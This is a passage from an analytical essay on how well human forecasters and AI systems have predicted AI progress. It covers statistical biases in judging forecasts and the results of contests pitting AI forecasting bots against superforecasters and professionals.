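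Counting surprises also overstates the evidence, because the questions are closely related. Suppose ten benchmark scores all turn out higher than the median forecast. If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, the chance of this would be about one in 1,000. But when AI companies find a better training method, scores on many benchmarks rise together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, ten questions provide about as much information about average bias as 1.4 independent ones. Much of the recent record may reflect one event, the faster progress that began in 2024, which forecasters missed partly because they underestimated how well reinforcement learning would work.

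Reviews like Todd's can also exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress, because underestimates become apparent before overestimates. AI may pass the level forecast for December as early as May, but nobody can tell that the forecast was too high until December. Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2032. About ten will happen by the end of 2026, and each will look like an error of about six years. The other 90 will still be open, so any that happen later than forecast can't yet offset those ten. The 2025 survey avoids this bias because all its benchmark questions had the same deadline, and its results were much more balanced.

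Another possibility is that the methods are fine but the forecasters used them badly. *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that superforecasters don't seem to know much about AI and made very inaccurate forecasts of compute. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting the two mistakes about trends, though the evidence covers less than a year.

On balance, the record supports a narrower conclusion than Alexander's. Forecasters who relied on the slower pace of earlier years did badly, but people who followed AI closely predicted benchmarks a year ahead fairly well. Mathematics provides the strongest evidence of an anomaly, because no trend in test scores indicated when AI would start proving famous conjectures. Four years of closely related questions are not enough evidence to tell whether careful forecasters would keep making such errors.

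### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have themselves become good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, where half the questions come from data series such as share prices and half from forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat.

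It is also unclear how much of this skill is the AI's own, because participants can see the market's price on questions from forecasting platforms. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Without the price, the institute's baseline models scored 51.5, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

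Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest on 99 questions between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals had three days for each question and the bots had 90 minutes. The bots scored −20 in spring 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 the following season (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), where a score below zero means that they did worse than the professionals. On yes-or-no questions, −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did, and −0.26 means 0.3% less. Both 2026 gaps could easily be due to chance.

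de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind about this progress. In 2025 de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer contest.

There is much less evidence that AI systems can forecast AI progress. Alexander includes AI forecasters among those who gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved in 2026. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on advances in eight scientific fields. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The model's predicted dates were also an average of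 9.5 months too late.

That test may make the models look worse at forecasting than they are. Every advance it covered had happened by March 2026, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would tend to give dates that were too late. GPT-5.4 did about as badly on events before its training cutoff, which suggests that the questions were hard partly because they were worded narrowly.

The instructions people give AI forecasters could also matter. Metaculus tells its bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is sensible for a contest in which 67% of yes-or-no questions resolve "no", but for AI progress it would encourage the same error human forecasters have been making.
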